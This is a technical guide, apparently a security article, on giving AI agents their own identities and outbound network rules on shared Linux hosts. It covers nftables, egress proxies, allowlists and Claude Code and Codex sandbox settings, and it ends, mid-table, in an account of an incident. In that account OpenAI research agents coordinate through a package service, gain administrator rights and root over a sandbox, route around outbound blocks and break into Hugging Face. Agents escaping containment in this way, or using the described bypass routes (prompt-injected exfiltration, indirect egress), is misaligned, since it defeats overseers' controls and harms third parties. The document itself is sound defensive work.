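In an interview with Help Net Security, Thakker distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from agents that do a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets handles every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it acts only under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change labels and routing. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so its requests carry the engineer's identity as well as its own.

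Giving an agent its own authority also suits work that runs when nobody is signed in. If the coding agent updates libraries every night, there is no current user whose token the gateway could exchange, and storing the administrator's token would recreate the long-lived secret. But anyone who can give the agent instructions can use its full permissions, so an agent doing this kind of work should have few permissions and accept tasks from few people.

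Delegation works best when people with different permissions share an agent. It adds much less protection when an administrator is asking, because an administrator may do almost everything, which leaves only the agent's own limits to restrict the request. Those limits have to be narrow whoever is asking. An agent can also combine delegation with its own identity. The coding agent could reach the package mirror and the model service as itself, and the repository on behalf of whoever set the task.

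Delegation also fails if people give the agent their passwords. NIST notes that an agent can use a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to ask its user for more information, which could include login details. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information. Administrators should refuse any request for login details, even when the agent needs the access to finish its task.

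### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems, proposed a project on identifying software and AI agents and controlling their access. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), sets no requirements. It proposes applying existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM (used to create and remove identities across many systems), to agents inside companies. The project would cover how to distinguish agents from people, grant agents permissions, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track the data that influenced them. The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

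Booth and colleagues also listed questions they could not yet answer, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task.

Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the paper drew around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and that more favoured adapting them. NIST also widened the project to include agents that consumers use.

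Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

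The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples, which would be more useful to an administrator than the principles. NIST had not published the guide as of early December 2026, and the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as soliciting comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term for AI that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use.

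### Testing whether the identities are separate

Incomplete separation often goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, because the agent works equally well with a borrowed login. A team can test for it beforehand with a harmless action that leaves a record, such as creating an empty branch in the code repository. The administrator and the agent each do this once, in random order, from the same host. A colleague who saw neither then tries to tell from the repository's records who created which branch. A guess would be right half the time, so the team should repeat the test. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is 1 in 32.

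The colleague should check which credential uploaded each branch, not the author's name on the change. In Git, the usual system for tracking code changes, the program that makes a change supplies that name as text, so an agent using the administrator's settings will put the administrator's name on its work. The team should repeat the test at every service the agent uses, since one copied login can make it fail at one service while it passes at the others.

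Another sign of failure is that nobody can disable the agent without locking out its owner. Thakker described agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud services in about 36 hours. Disabling an account like that would stop the agents but also lock out the engineer, who may be the person best able to repair the damage. To check for this problem, the team revokes the agent's credentials while the administrator is working. The agent's next request should fail without disrupting the administrator's work.

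Several agents may also share one credential, as agents at OpenAI did with a package service. Their actions then look identical in that service's records, and revoking the credential stops all of them. The team can run the branch test with two agents in place of the agent and the administrator, then revoke one agent's credential and check that the other agent's still works. If a proxy holds the credentials, the team should check the service's records as well as the proxy's, because the proxy may record agents separately when the service does not.

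A passed test shows whose credential made a request, but not why the request was made. According to TechInformed, joint guidance from CISA and its partners warns that when someone manipulates a trusted agent, the audit log can look legitimate because the action ran under the agent's own identity. Investigators also need to know what task the agent was given and who assigned it.

### Stepping into an agent's session

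Sometimes an administrator has to take over, for example when the coding agent has left a repair half finished. If the administrator works under the agent's account, 2001, the administrator's actions appear in the records as the agent's. If the administrator signs in to other services from that session, the agent may keep those logins afterwards.

The administrator should first pause the agent, so that the two are not acting under one name at once. The administrator can often find the fault by reading the agent's logs and files from their own account. But they should not run anything from the agent's folders under that account, because a script the agent wrote would then have the administrator's permissions. Some development tools run scripts automatically when someone opens a project.

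If the fault appears only under the agent's account, the administrator should log in with their own account and then switch to account 2001 with `sudo`, which normally records who switched and when. The switch also gives the administrator the agent's identity at other services. SPIFFE's documentation shows a user running a command as another account and receiving that account's certificate and private key. Because other services will attribute the administrator's actions to the agent, the administrator should note the start and end times in the task's record.

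While working as account 2001, the administrator should not forward SSH keys, sign in to the cloud or type a password into the agent's conversation. The administrator should make any repair that needs wider permissions in a separate terminal under account 1000. Before restarting the agent, the administrator should delete any files created while working as account 2001, revoke any credential that entered the session by mistake, and start a new session with newly issued credentials.

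## Enforcing separate outbound rules on one Linux host

Even under its own account, the agent in the running example can use the administrator's VPN route and the metadata endpoint unless network rules block it. The kernel is the best place for those rules because every connection made by a program on the host passes through it.

Some teams instead filter the text of the agent's commands, for instance by forbidding `ssh` or `curl`. This is much weaker, because a program can open the same connection in many ways. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

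### How the kernel recognises an agent's connection

A packet carries addresses and port numbers but no account number. The host's kernel can still link a packet to an account, because a process opens a network socket through the kernel before using the network. The socket is the kernel's record of one end of a connection, and the kernel stores the process's account with it. When a packet leaves the socket, a firewall on the host can look up that account.

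The firewall on current Linux systems is usually nftables, which administrators control with the `nft` command. The command's manual, Arch Linux's *nft* (2026), lists a selector, `meta skuid`, that matches the user ID of the socket a packet came from. The equivalent in the older iptables is the owner match.

nftables applies its rules at fixed points in the kernel, called hooks. Packets from programs on the host pass through the output hook, while packets that the host relays for other machines or containers pass through the forward hook. Rules that use `meta skuid` belong at the output hook. The selector does not work on incoming packets, as Miettinen (2022), in *netfilter*, noted when proposing one that would.

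Linux offers several other ways to identify an agent's connections. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how OpenShell, the company's software for confining agents, also checks the program file that opens the connection.

| Selector | What it checks or limits | What child processes inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Socket owner | The account that created the socket | The same account, unless a program changes it |
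| Control group (processes that the service manager tracks together) | The group in which a process created the socket | The same group |
| systemd address rules (limits in a service's settings) | The address at the other end | The same limits, through the service's control group |
| Network namespace | Which network devices and routes exist for the process | The same namespace |
| Landlock (limits that a process places on itself) | The port number | The same limits, which they cannot remove |
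| Executable path and hash, in OpenShell | The program file that opened the connection, or one that launched it | A launcher's permission, if the policy lists the launcher |

### Where each selector falls short

Matching on the socket owner suits the running example best, because account 2001 already exists and its number stays the same when the agent restarts. It fails whenever the agent gets another process to open the connection, such as a command running as root or a local service. It also cannot separate two agents that share an account.

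Control groups can separate two agents under one account, but they are harder to use. Morfikov (2024), in *Systemd, cgrupsv2, cgrulesengd, and nftables*, quotes Andrei Borzenkov's explanation that nftables checks the socket's control group, not the process's. If a process opens a socket and then moves to another group, the socket may still count as part of the old one, though Borzenkov only suspected this. Oracle's *How libcgroup saved the day* lists "sockets left behind" as a problem in a similar set-up.

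nftables also looks up a control group's path when it loads a rule, so nobody can write a rule for a group that does not exist yet. Koutný (2024), replying in the same discussion, suggested a setting called NFTSet in systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems. According to systemd's manual page *systemd.resource-control(5)*, a control group's number changes every time its service restarts, and NFTSet adds the current number to a list that firewall rules can use. But systemd ignores any failure to update the list. A rule should therefore use the list to grant access and never to take it away, so that a failed update leaves the agent with too little access and not too much.

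An agent can also leave its control group without special permission. If account 2001 is allowed to schedule jobs, the host's scheduler will start them in a different control group. The jobs still run under account 2001, so a rule based on the socket owner applies to them.

systemd's address rules are the easiest to add, since they go in the same file that starts the agent. `IPAddressDeny=any` with `IPAddressAllow=127.0.0.1` limits a service to the host's own loopback address, which programs on one machine use to talk to each other. The word `any` covers both IPv4 and IPv6, the two versions of internet addressing in use.

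But these rules ignore port numbers, so the agent could reach every service listening on that address. For example, if the administrator has opened an SSH tunnel from a local port to a database elsewhere, any account on the host can normally connect to that port, and these rules would not stop the agent from doing so. They also don't cover sockets that systemd opens and passes to the service, and they have no effect if the kernel lacks eBPF support for control groups. The manual therefore recommends not relying on them alone.

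A new network namespace has no route to the outside until someone adds one. The Linux man-pages describe a pair of virtual devices that works like a pipe between two namespaces. An administrator can place one end in the agent's namespace and connect the other only to the proxy. An earlier version of NVIDIA's guide describes this arrangement, and Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands in a similar way.

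However, a network namespace does not separate files. Many local services, including Docker and the key agent, accept requests through socket files, and a process in an empty network namespace can still use these files if their permissions allow it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) also cautions that namespaces "are not designed for access-control" and that their complexity can lead to security problems.

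Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself and all its future children without root. Afterwards they can add restrictions but not remove any. Landlock is useful on a machine where nobody can create a new account for the agent. But its network rules specify ports, not addresses, so a program limited to port 3128 can connect to that port on any machine it has a route to.

Landlock's protection also depends on the kernel's version. Version 4 of Landlock's interface added the ability to restrict TCP, which carries most web traffic and SSH, and version 10 added UDP, which carries most name lookups. Salaün recommends that programs skip any restrictions the running kernel doesn't support, so that they still work on old systems. The same agent may therefore have weaker limits on an older host, and an administrator should check the version before relying on them.

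OpenShell checks which program file is making a connection. It records a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, the first time the file is used, and refuses access if the hash later changes. A team could therefore allow `git` to reach the code repository while refusing other programs. The check protects less when the allowed program runs scripts. If the policy lists Python, a malicious installation script in Python has the same access as the agent's own code. NVIDIA also warns that a broad pattern covering many program files defeats the purpose of the check.

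### A rule set for the running example

This nftables file gives the three accounts different outbound access. It assumes that the egress proxy listens on port 3128 of the loopback address.

```
table inet agents {
  chain outbound {
    type filter hook output priority filter; policy accept;
    meta skuid 2001 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
    meta skuid 2001 counter reject
    meta skuid 2002 ip daddr 169.254.169.254 counter reject
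  }
}
```

The kernel checks the rules from top to bottom until one accepts or rejects the packet. Account 2001 may connect to the proxy, and the next rule rejects all its other traffic. Account 2002, which runs the proxy, may connect anywhere except 169.254.169.254, the usual address of the metadata endpoint. No rule matches account 1000, so the chain's policy applies and the administrator keeps full access. Each `counter` records how many packets its rule has rejected.

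`reject` is better than `drop` here because the blocked connection fails at once. With `drop`, the agent is left waiting for a reply, and the failure looks like a network fault.

This is default deny for account 2001 but not for the whole host. If somebody creates account 2003 for a second agent, that account will have unrestricted access until somebody adds a rule for it. A company that expects more agents could reserve a range of account numbers for them and write the rules for the range.

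The rules apply to every packet, not just the first in each connection, so loading them cuts off any connections account 2001 already has open that the rules don't allow. The rules disappear when the host restarts unless a saved file restores them. The agent's service should start only after that file has loaded, or the agent will briefly have open outbound access at every start-up.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same design in Boundary-Bench, a test of coding agents under security restrictions. A firewall rule applies to the agent's account, and a local proxy runs as root. Running the proxy under its own ordinary account is probably safer, because a flaw in the proxy would not then give an attacker root on the host.

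Five attempted connections show how the rules work in practice.

1. The agent installs a package through the proxy. The kernel accepts the install command's connection because it goes from account 2001 to port 3128 on the loopback address. No rule refuses the proxy's own connection to the package mirror, which is the only one the mirror sees.
2. A script ignores the proxy settings and connects directly to a numeric address on the internet. The socket belongs to account 2001 and the destination isn't the proxy, so the kernel refuses the connection. No name is involved, so a control that filtered only name lookups would have missed it.
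3. A command looks up a name itself. It sends a request to port 53, either on the host or on the company's name server, and the kernel refuses it. The agent rarely needs these lookups, because the proxy does them. Refusing them also closes a leak, since a program can put data into a name and the lookup may carry it to a stranger's name server.
4. The agent tries to log in to one of the 400 machines over SSH. The kernel refuses the connection before the agent can offer a key. The same command works for the administrator, whose socket belongs to account 1000. Going through the proxy fails too, since the machine is not on the allowlist.
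5. The agent asks the metadata endpoint for the machine's credentials. The kernel refuses the direct request. If a mistake in the proxy's allowlist let a request through, the last rule would still stop the proxy from connecting. Root and the administrator can still use the endpoint, which the cloud provider's own software on the host often needs.

The type of error helps administrators find out why a connection failed. In Boundary-Bench, direct connections are refused, so a refused connection suggests that a program is ignoring the proxy settings. The proxy returns a 403 ("forbidden") error for sites missing from its allowlist, so a 403 is a reason to check the allowlist, though a site can also return that error itself.

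Davidovich and colleagues also block all private address ranges, which companies use for their internal machines. In the running example, account 2002 has to reach the package mirror, which is an internal machine, so a team could permit the mirror's address and block the other private addresses. This would give some protection if somebody added a wrong name to the allowlist.

### Common configuration faults

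If the agent can run a command through `sudo`, any socket the command opens normally belongs to root, so the rules for account 2001 don't apply. The nftables wiki's *Matching packet metainformation* gives `ping` as an example of the same effect. Many systems install `ping` so that it always runs as root, and its traffic then matches root rather than the user who ran it. An administrator who tests the rules with `ping` may therefore conclude that they don't work.

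Leaving account 2001 out of the `sudo` rules fixes most of this. The service file that starts the agent can close the remaining routes to root:

```
[Service]
User=2001
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=127.0.0.1
```

`NoNewPrivileges` stops programs from gaining permissions when they start, so `sudo` fails and `ping` cannot become root. The empty `CapabilityBoundingSet` removes the individual powers that Linux can grant without full root access, such as changing firewall rules. The address lines repeat part of the nftables policy through a different mechanism, so some limits on the agent remain if somebody clears the firewall. Davidovich and colleagues use the same two privilege restrictions and also lock the root password.

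A second fault is that the agent can reach the network through local services that connect under their own accounts. On some systems, programs send name lookups to the host's resolver through a socket file, so the agent sends no network packet and the resolver makes the lookup from its own account. A mail server or Docker can also act for the agent. This indirect egress resembles Hardy's confused deputy.

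An administrator can find these services by listing the socket files on the host and checking which ones account 2001 can open. File permissions can block the account's access to most of them. Since version 9 of its interface, Landlock can also restrict connections to socket files. If the host doesn't need a service, removing it is simpler.

When the agent reads a file on a network drive, the kernel itself often fetches the data. Debian's *libxt_owner.man*, the manual for the iptables owner match, notes that packets from kernel threads usually have no owner. The rules above would also let these packets through, so account 2001 should have file permissions only for the network folders it needs.

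Another common fault occurs when a team moves its agent into a container and leaves the firewall file unchanged. All of the agent's outbound rules could then stop working without an error. A container usually has its own network namespace, and the host relays its packets. Debian's manual explains that relayed packets have no associated socket, so the owner match can't identify them. They also don't pass through the output hook.

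The remedy is to select containers by the network device they use. If the agent's containers all connect through a virtual device called `agents0`, this addition to the table stops the host from relaying their packets:

```
  chain containers {
    type filter hook forward priority filter; policy accept;
    iifname "agents0" counter reject
  }
```

For devices that come and go, the manual suggests `iifname`, which matches the device's name, because `iif` matches an internal number that can change. The containers can still send packets to the host itself, and the proxy has to listen on an address they can reach. A rule at the input hook, which handles packets addressed to the host, should therefore limit the containers to the proxy's port. NVIDIA avoids the problem on Docker and Podman, two common container systems, by turning off the container's networking and passing its requests through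 a private socket file.

The fourth fault is to write rules for IPv4 only. In nftables, a table without a stated family covers only IPv4. If the host also has an IPv6 connection, the agent can use it freely, and testing only IPv4 addresses won't reveal the gap. In the example, `inet` covers both. The rule that refuses account 2001 doesn't specify an address, so it applies to IPv6 as well.

The rule for the metadata endpoint covers only an IPv4 address, so the endpoint needs a second rule if the cloud provider also offers it over IPv6. The agent's settings should give the proxy's address as 127.0.0.1, not `localhost`, because `localhost` can resolve to the IPv6 loopback address, where the example permits no connection.

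### Choosing how far to separate the agent

A separate account with its own firewall rules is the cheapest form of separation, but it works only as long as the agent doesn't become root. Stronger forms cost more but keep working after more kinds of failure. The table compares costs only roughly because they depend on what a company already runs.

| Separation | Cost | Failure it survives | Failure it does not survive |
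|---|---|---|---|
| Own account and firewall rules | Low: a few lines of configuration | The agent ignores its proxy settings | The agent becomes root on the host |
| Own account and network namespace | Moderate: more network set-up and harder fault-finding | Somebody clears the firewall rules | A flaw in the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | Higher: memory, and a second operating system to update and monitor | The agent becomes root inside the virtual machine | A flaw in the software that runs virtual machines |
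| Separate host | Highest: another machine to pay for and maintain | A flaw in that software | Logins or network rules that let the agent reach the administrator's machines |

If the firewall rules are lost, a network namespace still isolates an agent only if the host does not forward the namespace's packets. Docker normally turns on IP forwarding, so administrators need to check this setting on a host that also runs Docker.

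Containers share the host's kernel and also depend on the software that starts them. Rashidi confirms that runc, which many agent sandboxes use to start containers, had a flaw, since patched, that let a specially made container escape to the host's files. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable AI models could find and exploit known weaknesses planted in containers. The test doesn't show that a model could escape from a well-configured container, but its results are a good reason to install updates promptly.

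An agent that becomes root inside a virtual machine can change only that virtual machine's rules. NVIDIA's OpenShell goes further and gives its virtual machines no network device. They communicate with the host over a separate channel, so there is no ordinary network connection to misconfigure.

Little evidence exists on how much safer each step is. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on a shared benchmark. The table is therefore based on how each mechanism works, not on measured failure rates.

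The choice often depends on whether the agent needs root. A coding agent that edits files and runs tests can usually work under an ordinary account. If it has to install system packages or control Docker, a separate account won't contain it, so it should have a virtual machine where root access can do little harm. The other main consideration is what else is on the host. In the running example, the administrator's access to 400 machines justifies a virtual machine even though the agent doesn't need root.

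### Why a second control has to be outside the host

Root can undo all the rules above. A single `nft` command clears every table, after which, according to Arch Linux, "no packet filtering will happen anymore". Root can also bypass the rules by starting a program under account 1000, which they do not restrict. An agent could gain root through a flaw in the kernel, a forgotten `sudo` rule or a service that runs as root and accepts the agent's requests.

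Many firewall files begin by clearing all existing rules, so reloading one that lacks the agent's rules can also remove them by accident. nftables can mark a table as belonging to one process, which prevents others from changing it. This protects against accidents but not against a hostile root user, who can stop the process that owns the table.

A second control therefore has to run where root on the shared host cannot control it. This could be a firewall elsewhere on the network, a cloud provider's firewall or, for an agent in a virtual machine, rules on the physical machine running it. NVIDIA pairs OpenShell's proxy with a separate outer fence for the same reason, and warns that an independent barrier is lost if the fence is missing or ineffective.

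If the agent and the administrator both connect from the shared host's address, an outside firewall can't distinguish between their accounts and has to permit all 405 destinations. The firewall would stop an agent that became root from reaching other sites on the internet, but the agent could still reach all 402 of the administrator's destinations.

The agent's traffic therefore needs a different address from the administrator's. The company can either run the agent in a virtual machine with its own address or move the administrator's outgoing SSH sessions to another machine. The outside firewall can then permit only the agent's three destinations, plus whatever the system needs for updates and name lookups. If the company also moves the proxy to a separate machine, it can cut the agent's destinations from three to one, and root on the agent's machine can no longer edit the allowlist or read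 the credentials the proxy holds.

The login that controls the outside firewall must also stay off the shared host. In the running example, the administrator signs in to the cloud console from that host. If that login can change the cloud provider's firewall, an agent that became root could use the login to open it, and both controls would fail.

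## Deciding which destinations an agent may reach

The egress proxy on the shared host has an allowlist of three destinations, which are the only other machines the agent can contact directly. The agent may still be able to reach others indirectly, through a listed service that has wider access. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used a package service to get onto the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

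### One request through the proxy

Suppose the coding agent has corrected the billing software and runs `git push` to upload the change to the repository at `code.example.com`.

1. The command finds the proxy's address in an environment variable, connects to the proxy and requests `code.example.com` on port 443.
2. The proxy compares the name and port with its allowlist. If they aren't there, it returns a 403 error without looking up the name.
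3. The proxy looks up the name's address and checks that as well. A permitted name can lead to the wrong machine, either by mistake or because somebody changed the domain's records. The proxy refuses the host's own loopback address, the metadata endpoint and any internal machine the agent doesn't need.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. If it looked up the name again at this point, it might get a different answer and connect to an address it had never checked.
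5. The command and the repository set up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. The proxy passes the encrypted data in both directions but can't read it.

A proxy can also decrypt the traffic. To do so, it sets up one encrypted connection with the command, using a certificate the command trusts, and another with the repository. It can then read each request's method, which indicates the kind of action (GET normally reads something and POST normally sends something), and its path, which identifies the project or file. The proxy could let the agent upload to the billing project and refuse requests for any other project. It can also attach the repository's token, so the agent never holds it.

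Anthropic offers the last of these as an option in Claude Code's sandbox. Commands receive a placeholder instead of the token, and the proxy substitutes the real token in requests to hosts the user has named. A stranger who obtained the placeholder could not log in with it. But if the user names no hosts, the proxy makes the substitution in requests to any permitted host, so each token should have its own list of hosts.

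Coding agents differ in how strictly they check addresses. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted name that resolves only to local addresses, such as loopback or the metadata endpoint, but allows one that resolves to a private company address. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's proxy blocks any name that resolves to a private address, even if the name is on the allowlist. In the running example, Codex's own proxy would therefore refuse the internal package mirror until somebody added an exception. OpenAI also cautions that a lookup result can change after Codex has checked it, and recommends additional lower-level controls where that is a concern.

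Programs that ignore the proxy settings can't connect from Anthropic's sandbox, even to a permitted host. Anthropic lists plain `ssh` and most database drivers among them. The agent should therefore use a repository's `https` address instead of its `ssh` address.

### Filtering by name or decrypting traffic

| | Filtering by name | Decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| What the proxy can check | Name, port, timing and amount of data | Also the method, path and contents |
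| Can it limit the agent to one project? | No | Yes |
| Can it add a credential to an encrypted request? | No | Yes |
| Who can read the traffic | The agent and the destination | Also anyone who controls the proxy |
| Common problem | Many unrelated customers may share a permitted name | Some programs reject the proxy's certificate |

A proxy that filters by name relies on the name the agent's program gives it. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses, and the name inside the encrypted connection may not match the one outside it. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could reach unlisted sites this way, and that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out.

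Decrypting traffic closes most of these gaps but makes a compromise of the proxy more dangerous. The agent's programs have to trust certificates that the proxy creates, so anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to them. The administrator should therefore install the proxy's certificate for account 2001 only. If it were in the host's shared list of trusted authorities, a thief could also impersonate the cloud console to the administrator.

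Claude Code's built-in option for decrypting traffic is experimental, and it can add credentials but not filter contents. A company that wants to filter contents can run its own proxy instead. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and address check then no longer apply to that traffic, so the company's proxy has to perform those checks itself.

A company can treat different destinations differently. Filtering by name is probably enough for an internal package mirror, because the company controls everything behind that name. Decrypting traffic is more useful for public services, where the company's account is one of many under the same name.

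### Building the allowlist

A team can start by running the agent on typical tasks for a week or two, in a disposable virtual machine that holds no real credentials, while the proxy records every name the agent contacts. Moltis' *Trusted network*, the documentation for a small agent project, gives a sample record in which 423 of 847 requests go to a JavaScript package registry and 312 to GitHub, so two names account for 87% of the requests. These figures only illustrate the format, but they show how a count can quickly identify the destinations that receive most of an agent's traffic.

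Before a destination goes on the list of permitted ones, somebody has to be able to explain what it is for. Its appearance in the trial's traffic is not enough, because if the agent read a malicious instruction during the trial, the record could include the attacker's site. How often the agent contacted a destination doesn't show whether it is needed either, since a frequent one may only collect usage statistics and a rare one may be essential to a monthly job.

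Sorting the names into four groups makes this easier. For the running example, the result might look like this:

| Group | Names in the trial record | What the team permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | The provider's interface; its usage-statistics site | The interface |
| Packages | Two public registries; a file-hosting site | Downloads from the internal mirror |
| Code | The company's repository; a public code site | The billing project in the company's repository |
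| Tools | A documentation site | Nothing directly; a separate tool server fetches the pages |

The entries for the model service depend on how the company buys access to the model. If it uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Claude Code sends its model traffic to that cloud. But Anthropic explains that Claude Code's web-fetching tool still contacts `api.anthropic.com` for a safety check unless the company turns that check off.

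Vendors also provide ready-made groups of destinations. In GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a workflow can permit groups such as `github` and `node` and block `python`, and blocked entries take precedence over permitted ones. These groups save work but are often too broad. GitHub's recommended list for its Copilot agent covers package registries for 12 programming languages, and most projects need only one or two.

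Exact names are safer than wildcards, which cover every name under a domain. CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, advises customers in its *Network requirements* to use exact names even for its own domains, because a wildcard permits more names than the product needs. Specifying a port also limits access. In Claude Code, an entry without a port permits every port on that host.

Each entry needs an owner and a review date, which the team can keep beside the rule:

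```
destination: code.example.com:443
group: code
purpose: propose changes to the billing project
permitted: read the project, upload branches
owner: head of the billing team
review: 5 March 2027
```

The team then enforces the list and checks which requests the proxy refuses, since a list that is too short makes tasks fail. The owner decides whether to add a destination, and someone answering a permission prompt shouldn't extend the list casually. In Claude Code, answering "Yes, and don't ask again" saves the new destination for future sessions. The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks unlisted destinations without a prompt. On the review date, the owner removes any entry that the agent hasn't used and nobody can justify.

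### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

Codex blocks network access by default for commands on the user's machine, while Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The table describes Claude Code as of October 2026 and Codex as of mid-2026. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* is the source for the settings of Codex cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's machines.

| | Claude Code on the user's machine | Codex on the user's machine | Codex cloud |
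|---|---|---|---|
| Default for shell commands | The user's own network access, subject to permission rules and prompts | No network access | Full access during setup, then none |
| What happens at a new destination | With the sandbox on, Claude Code normally asks the user | Codex asks before running a command that needs the network | Codex blocks it |
| After the user turns the control or access on | The sandbox's list of permitted sites starts empty | Commands can connect anywhere unless the user also turns on the proxy | The user chooses an empty list, a preset or all sites |

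Codex is the safer of the two as installed. But a user who turns on its network access can easily permit too much, because the setting that allows access is separate from the one that limits it. A user who wants Codex to reach only one public site, here the invented `docs.example.org`, needs both:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "docs.example.org" = "allow" }
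```

With only the first two lines, Codex's commands can connect to any site.

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. It may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but an earlier rule that allows the command also allows the retry. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

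In Codex cloud, the setup phase deserves the most attention because setup scripts have full internet access and can use the secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, but a malicious package that runs during setup could read them and send them out.

On a shared host, a team should treat these settings as an extra layer on top of the host's firewall. The firewall applies to everything that runs under account 2001, including the parts of Claude Code that its sandbox doesn't cover, and it doesn't depend on each user choosing the right options.

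### How data leaves through a permitted destination

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub. The description contains a command that sends the latest commit message, a note about a change to the code, to a stranger's server. An allowlist would stop this if the server weren't on it. But an attacker could instead send the data to a permitted site where anyone can open an account, and the proxy would allow the connection because the site's name is approved.

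Long preset lists have this problem. Codex cloud's "Common dependencies" preset contains 71 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that the preset still allows data to get out in several ways, and that attacks which researchers have demonstrated still work. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in such warnings, but they are consistent with Anthropic's caution about broad domains.

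Codex cloud can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that programs normally use for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still send data out by putting it in the web address it requests. A thousand requests with 2,000 characters of data in each address could send about two megabytes, far more than a set of passwords.

Several measures reduce this risk:

- The company can use destinations it controls, such as an internal mirror instead of a public registry.
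- A decrypting proxy can remove any login the agent supplies and attach the company's own, so that data sent to a public service goes to the company's account and not to a stranger's.
- The proxy can limit how much data the agent sends to each destination and alert somebody when the amount is unusual.

None of these is as reliable as keeping sensitive files away from account 2001 in the first place.

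### Restricting name lookups

The firewall on the shared host stops the agent's account, 2001, from leaking data through its own name lookups. The proxy has to check the allowlist before it looks up a name, or the agent could leak data through the proxy's lookups.

Agents in other environments sometimes need to look up names themselves. They should use a restricted resolver, a name server that answers only for permitted names and refuses all others without passing them on. An ordinary company name server isn't suitable because it forwards almost any query to the internet. Wildcards weaken a restricted resolver. If the list permits every name under `example.net`, the agent can put any text before `.example.net`, and whoever runs that domain's name server will receive that text.

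### Separate rules for tool servers

A tool server is a program that does a job for an agent, such as searching documentation or querying a database. If the server has wider network access than the agent, the agent may be able to use that access through its requests to the server. Claude Code's list of permitted domains does not apply to local tool servers or the built-in web-fetching tool.

In the running example, the documentation tool server should therefore run under its own account, say 2004, with its own list. Suppose that it listens on port 4000 and that the proxy opens a further port, 3129, which permits only the documentation site. The administrator adds these rules above the one that rejects account 2001's other traffic:

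```
meta skuid 2001 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 4000 accept
meta skuid 2004 ct state established accept
meta skuid 2004 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 3129 accept
meta skuid 2004 counter reject
```

The agent can now send requests to the tool server and receive responses. The tool server can open new connections only to port 3129, which the agent can't reach. The tool should accept a search term or page title rather than a full web address, so that the agent has less control over what the tool requests.

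The host's firewall can't limit a tool server that another company runs on its own machines, but the team can still choose which of the server's functions the agent may call and what data to send it. The provider can also narrow the service, as OpenAI does with Codex's web search, which by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI still advises users to treat these results as untrusted.

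### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research network that was meant to keep many of its agents off the internet. Each training or test run had its own containers. Agents got software packages from JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its network. Artifactory had internet access, but only so that it could download packages. Many workloads logged in with the same credential, which also let them store files there.

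The trouble began during training and became serious later, during cybersecurity tests. On 8 May 2026, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't download. It tried to get them through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to contact sites on the internet.

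On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Heavy use by agents then made the service fail late on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Tests resumed on 7 July.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and started a new message board there, this time without logging in. The next day, an agent that had gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, which had wider network access than the agent did.

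#### The missed signals

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity at least three times before agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
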